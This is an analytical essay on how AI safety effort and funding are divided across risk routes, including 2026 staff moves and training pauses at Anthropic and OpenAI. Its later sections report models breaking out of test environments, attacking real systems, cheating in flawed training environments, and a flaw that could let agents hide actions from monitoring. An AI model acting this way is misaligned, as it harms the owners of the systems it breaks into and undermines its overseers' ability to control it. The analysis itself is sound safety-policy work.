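
Shares also leave out the overall level of risk. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent can give the same shares as someone who puts it at 50 percent. And shares reflect the safety work that respondents expect before any catastrophe. A respondent might give a scenario a low share because they expect other funders to deal with it. If a funder then cut spending on that scenario because of its low share, the estimate could become wrong.

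The Delphi study gives absolute probabilities, which avoids some of these problems, but a risk's average probability still isn't the chance that it is the worst. Each expert rated only some of the risks, so the researchers also couldn't count how many experts put each risk first.

In a separate question, all the experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 percent. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5 percent, so the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. This question is closer to asking which risk is worst, but the share of experts who put a risk in their top three is not the probability that it is the largest risk.

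To supply the missing estimate of how likely each route is to be the worst, a survey would need to specify the catastrophe, the period and how much safety work each route will receive. It could then ask respondents to imagine that a thorough investigation had measured each route's risk, and to divide 100 points among the routes according to how likely each was to have the largest risk. Each respondent would need to consider every route. Repeating the question with the safety work divided differently would show whether respondents expected the worst route to change.

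The funder would also need to know how much a given amount of extra work would reduce each route's risk if that route were the worst. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk is, but they suggest a separate Delphi study of how well mitigations work.

### The weight on "other"

In the 2020 survey, "other" had the highest median share, but funders cannot easily budget for it. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up at the time. Most of the scenarios the survey named had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

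The 20 percent is probably spread over many possibilities, so it doesn't mean that some unknown route is larger than each of the known ones. But it suggests that a funder who divided the whole budget among known routes would miss part of the danger. Cross-cutting work might help with dangers that nobody has described, and a small budget for finding new scenarios could identify some of the dangers in "other" so that people can work on them. The Delphi study had no "other" option. Its 24 categories come from a review of 74 earlier lists, which makes large omissions less likely, but the study would still omit any danger that was on none of those lists.

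### How experts expect humanity to survive

Even experts who agree about the size of a risk can disagree about what to do, because they have different reasons for thinking humanity will survive. The four layers of safety that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe in *AI Survival Stories* correspond to four accounts of how humanity could avoid destruction by AI:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
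- Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Some extremely powerful systems would destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Suppose two experts both put the risk of takeover at 20 percent. The first expects governments to ban the most dangerous research, and the second expects researchers to succeed in giving AI safe goals. Both would give the same answer in a survey, but the first might want money spent on drafting and enforcing international agreements, while the second might want it spent on alignment research. An expert who expected scientific barriers to prevent takeover would probably see less need for either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise argue that different ways of avoiding takeover call for different responses.

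The survival stories also differ in how much they would reduce the risks from other routes. A ban that kept AI from becoming extremely powerful could lower the risks from weapons and seizures of power as well as from AI takeover. Giving AI safe goals would do less to stop a small group from using obedient AI to take over a country. So a funder who asked experts how they expect humanity to survive, as well as how large each risk is, would learn more about which work the experts think could lower several risks.

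## Where AI safety money and staff have gone

The value of another dollar on a route depends on how much that route has already received, so a funder also needs to know what others are spending. Foundations such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and AI companies all pay for safety work. The companies' accounts are especially useful for studying how effort moves. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved staff to safety work or paused training, and their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. These accounts leave out foundations and governments, so they can't show how the whole field divides its effort.

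### What the companies disclose

In its safety plans, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, names four areas where it needs to be much better prepared. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of which risk routes each area could affect, though Anthropic doesn't sort the areas by route.

| Area | Aim | Routes it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Prevent theft, sabotage or manipulation of models | Takeover, weapons, seizure of power |
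| Safeguards | Prevent dangerous use of models | Weapons, seizure of power |
| Alignment | Keep models from causing harm on their own | Takeover |
| Policy | Show policymakers how to manage AI risks | Possibly all five |

Even exact staff numbers for these areas would not show how much effort goes into each risk route. If a company had 100 people in security, 60 in safeguards and 40 in alignment, either 40 or 140 people would be working to prevent takeover, depending on whether security counted. None of the four areas is specifically about gradual disempowerment or accidental military escalation, though policy work could address both.

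Computing power is another measure of effort. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute and how much of its research is done by AI systems. Such figures are most useful to a safety funder if they separate safety research from other work and then divide the safety research by risk route.

According to TechSpot, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that monitoring, one kind of safety work, takes roughly 20 percent as much inference compute (the compute used to run trained models) as the models being monitored. This doesn't mean that a fifth of OpenAI's compute goes to safety, because training also uses compute. Unlike the cost of a research team, the cost of monitoring rises as people use the models more.

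Companies may keep some details private because publishing them could make AI development more dangerous. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup could help other companies go faster.

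METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a safety team that stays the same size has about half as long to prepare for each advance and could fall behind.

### Uncertainty about values

Spending figures also don't show why a funder divided the money as it did. Open Philanthropy used the term "worldview diversification" for putting substantial resources behind each of several outlooks it found plausible. An outlook combines moral values with broad beliefs about the world. One might give most weight to people alive today, and another to humanity's long-term future. This policy mainly responds to uncertainty about values, not the uncertainty about routes that the marginal-value rule addresses.

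The two kinds of uncertainty can lead to the same split of money but call for different reactions to evidence. Suppose a funder has two units of money and assigns one to each of two outlooks. Under the first, harm is measured by deaths over the next few decades, and AI-aided weapons have an 80 percent chance of being the worst route. Under the second, harm is measured by permanent loss of human control, and takeover has an 80 percent chance of being the worst route. If returns fall as in the earlier two-route example, the funder spends one unit on weapons and one on takeover. A second funder with two units has only one outlook and considers the two routes equally likely to be worst. This funder also divides the money equally.

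Then a study doubles the odds, under either outlook, that takeover is the worst route. The second funder should raise takeover's share to 67 percent. The first should change nothing, because the outlook that favoured weapons still gives weapons a 67 percent chance of being the worst route, and takeover already has a full unit. So someone who saw only the grants could not tell whether a funder that left its grants unchanged had made a mistake.

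Funders may also be unsure which methods will work, and Krakovna recommended a portfolio of approaches for this reason. This kind of uncertainty led to a dispute about the field's early priorities.

### The shift away from reinforcement learning

In 2022, critics complained that AI safety researchers had stayed with reinforcement learning for too long. They said a few early researchers had thought it the most promising path to advanced AI. The field also encouraged people studying the safety of deep learning to use reinforcement learning because it was more general, as other learning problems can be restated in its terms. The critics replied that the extra generality made the research harder. They thought an earlier move to deep learning might have brought faster progress and attracted more researchers.

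The critics gave no figures for how the field had divided its effort, and the later success of deep learning doesn't prove that the original choice was wrong. In the two-route example, a funder who thinks route A has a 70 percent chance of being worst should spend 92 percent of the budget on it, even though B will turn out to be worst 30 percent of the time. If the reasonable odds were only 60 to 40, 92 percent was too much even if A turned out to be worst. Judging the early researchers fairly requires knowing what odds were reasonable at the time and how quickly returns fell as more people joined.

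The early work on reinforcement learning also looks more useful now than it did in 2022, because companies use the method to train their leading models and it can teach them to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a disproportionately large cause of misaligned behaviour is flawed training environments, in which a model can earn rewards by cheating or cannot succeed without it. The critics could answer that today's models are also built with deep learning, so researchers who knew only reinforcement learning would have been poorly prepared for them.

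### How Anthropic and OpenAI moved effort in 2026

From July 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their models gained access to real computer systems without permission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that happened during tests of the models.

Anthropic made its best-known move, the transfer of 150 product engineers, before these disclosures. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists the transfer among the changes Anthropic announced on 31 August, but Anthropic's own post says the security effort began in early April. The table shows the main moves by both companies.

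| When in 2026 | Company | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Began a security effort that took in about 150 product engineers and some researchers | Most teams met the conditions for returning by early summer |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month | Faulty environments returned to use only after repairs |
| August | Anthropic | Paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Tests and most training had resumed by 31 August |
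| August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks | Smaller training runs continued |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed its next model and began moving over 100 more staff to safety work | Training of the next model should begin in January |

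In April, Anthropic's security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. A new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using too many autonomous AI agents for older monitoring methods to handle. Anthropic also feared that its systems for checking training environments were falling behind, and during the freeze it found problems in over 10 percent of the environments it was using. These moves resemble the earlier example of a team that leaves its route before another risk becomes the largest.

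OpenAI was more clearly responding to events. Fortune (2026) reports that the company announced its August pause after its models broke out of a test environment in July. OpenAI said it had used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause.

OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before resuming training.

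Anthropic's latest transfer of technical staff to safety work is its largest known since April. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, inference and pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It is now moving over 100 more, including senior team leaders, and delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models.

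### Whether the incidents changed the estimated risk

The incidents gave companies some new information about what their models might do. Anthropic assessed four incidents involving its own models and found that the models tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had seen milder forms of both faults before. It concluded that known kinds of misalignment could have more severe consequences than it had thought, not that this was a new kind.

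Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The incidents should therefore raise the estimated risk from reckless AI systems more than from scheming ones. This matters for allocation because better isolation of a test environment might stop a reckless system but fail against one that plans around the isolation.

The number of incidents is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in other settings. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, across seven runs, and no others as serious. But in most of those transcripts, a model probably had no chance to attack a real system. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, the model that had behaved worst took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The incidents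 may therefore have been rare mainly because the right conditions were. Anthropic warns that the simulations may not predict real-world behaviour, and thinks these faults are unlikely to appear in ordinary use.

The burst of disclosures also makes the danger look more sudden than it was. OpenAI's report in July prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it eventually found an incident from January. Google's September disclosure concerned attacks in May and followed an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in evaluations that the same outside partner had built, so a funder should give them less weight than four independent failures.

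Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in an August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report covers the period to 15 July. Anthropic began the search that uncovered its own incidents after that date, so those incidents probably don't explain the higher rating.

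An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence about the cause. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could easily cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It had not behaved as badly before this training. Cheating during training can therefore make a model more dangerous, so Anthropic has good reason to assign staff to repair the environments.

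Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the worst-behaved model's biased reasoning, though, and it found that such reasoning had generally become less common in its newer models. On this evidence, the incidents more likely show that the risk had been underestimated than that each new model is more reckless than the last. They also drew much more attention to the risk, and some of the later moves may be a response to that attention. Amodei's statement about November doesn't rule this out, because a company can act under general pressure without responding to any one incident.

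### What the companies gave up

Both companies seem to have taken most of the effort from developing AI rather than from other safety work. In April, Anthropic's product teams stopped work on most new features, and some of its researchers moved off pretraining and reinforcement learning. The staff who moved later in the year came mainly from similar work. The April effort also took priority over other research where necessary, and Anthropic does not say whether any of that research was on safety.

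The staff probably came from outside safety, so work on other routes didn't have to shrink. Putting too many people on one route was therefore less harmful, just as overspending on a route is less harmful when the money is new. But those people could have worked on a different route, so the companies still had to judge where they would help most.

A delay in training could help with several routes at once. If a more capable model arrives six weeks later, people working to prevent weapons attacks, takeover and seizures of power all have six more weeks to prepare, provided no other company releases an equally capable model in the meantime. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead for Anthropic, and if the company were only one month ahead, the world would gain at most a month.

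The amount of work lost by switching in April depended on how quickly the engineers could become useful. If they moved for three months and lost one month of output learning the new work, then by the earlier formula, security work had to be at least 1.5 times as valuable as their old work to justify the move, or twice as valuable if they lost another month on returning. Product engineers who secured systems they already knew may have lost less time, while researchers who moved from pretraining to safeguards may have lost more.

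While Anthropic paused outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, testers could not discover new dangers or check the company's own results. A short pause was probably still worthwhile, because more testing in the same faulty environments could have led to more break-ins.

Most of the moves are easy to reverse. In April, Anthropic set strict conditions for each team's return, and most teams met them within a few months. Setting the conditions in advance made it less likely that staff would stay on security after the need had passed. Training of Anthropic's next model should start in January, but Mathur gives no date for the return of the staff who moved in November.

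Companies can restart paused training, but they can't recover the lost time, and Amodei writes of "costly delays". Outsiders also have trouble judging whether a company restarted too soon. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said in October that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

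### Routes that produce no incidents

People who worry about neglected routes can also cite a gap in safeguards disclosed in Anthropic's August report. The company uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. It considers this the most serious disclosure in the report, yet most news coverage led with the higher rating for misalignment. A missing filter can go unnoticed for months because it raises no alarm when someone makes a dangerous request.

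The coverage reflects what journalists noticed, so it doesn't show where Anthropic put its staff. Other evidence suggests that work on the weapons route continued. In February, the company set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says it reached this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. This is only one goal, and Anthropic assessed its own success, but it is evidence against the idea that the incidents drew everyone away from work on weapons risks.

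Automated AI research is another danger that might grow without any incidents. If AI systems speed up the development of better AI, they could raise several risks before safety researchers can respond. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

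In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic has taken a small step to address this danger. After training a model that advances the frontier of capability, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve future models. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei says the company could extend the wait, and he has proposed that the law require one of 60 to 90 days.

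None of the moves in the table put staff specifically on gradual disempowerment, accidental military escalation or seizures of power. Better security could stop people from stealing a model to seize power, but it would do less to stop people who already control one. Anthropic may still be right to leave most of this work to others. It can repair its own training environments more easily than an outside group, while governments are better placed to keep armed forces from misreading an AI system's signal. Whether the field is neglecting these routes depends on whether anyone else is covering them.

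The harm from neglect also depends on how the risks combine. Suppose takeover carries a risk of 12 percent and gradual disempowerment 10 percent, and new staff cut takeover risk by 4 points. Under the strict weakest-link structure, where overall risk equals the risk of the worst route, overall risk falls by only 2 points, because disempowerment becomes the worst route. If the routes are independent, it falls by 3.6 points. Someone who accepts the strict structure should therefore worry much more that the companies have put too many people on one route than someone who thinks the routes are independent.

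Anthropic's April move is the easiest to defend. The company acted on a forecast before the disclosures began, took people mainly from product development and set clear conditions for ending the move. The pauses in August and September were also reasonable, because the companies had found specific faults and risked more break-ins if they carried on unchanged. The November transfer is harder to judge. It adds staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, but some of those people might have reduced risk more by working on a route that has produced no incidents. That depends on how many people already worked on each route, inside and outside the company, and how much a few more would achieve.
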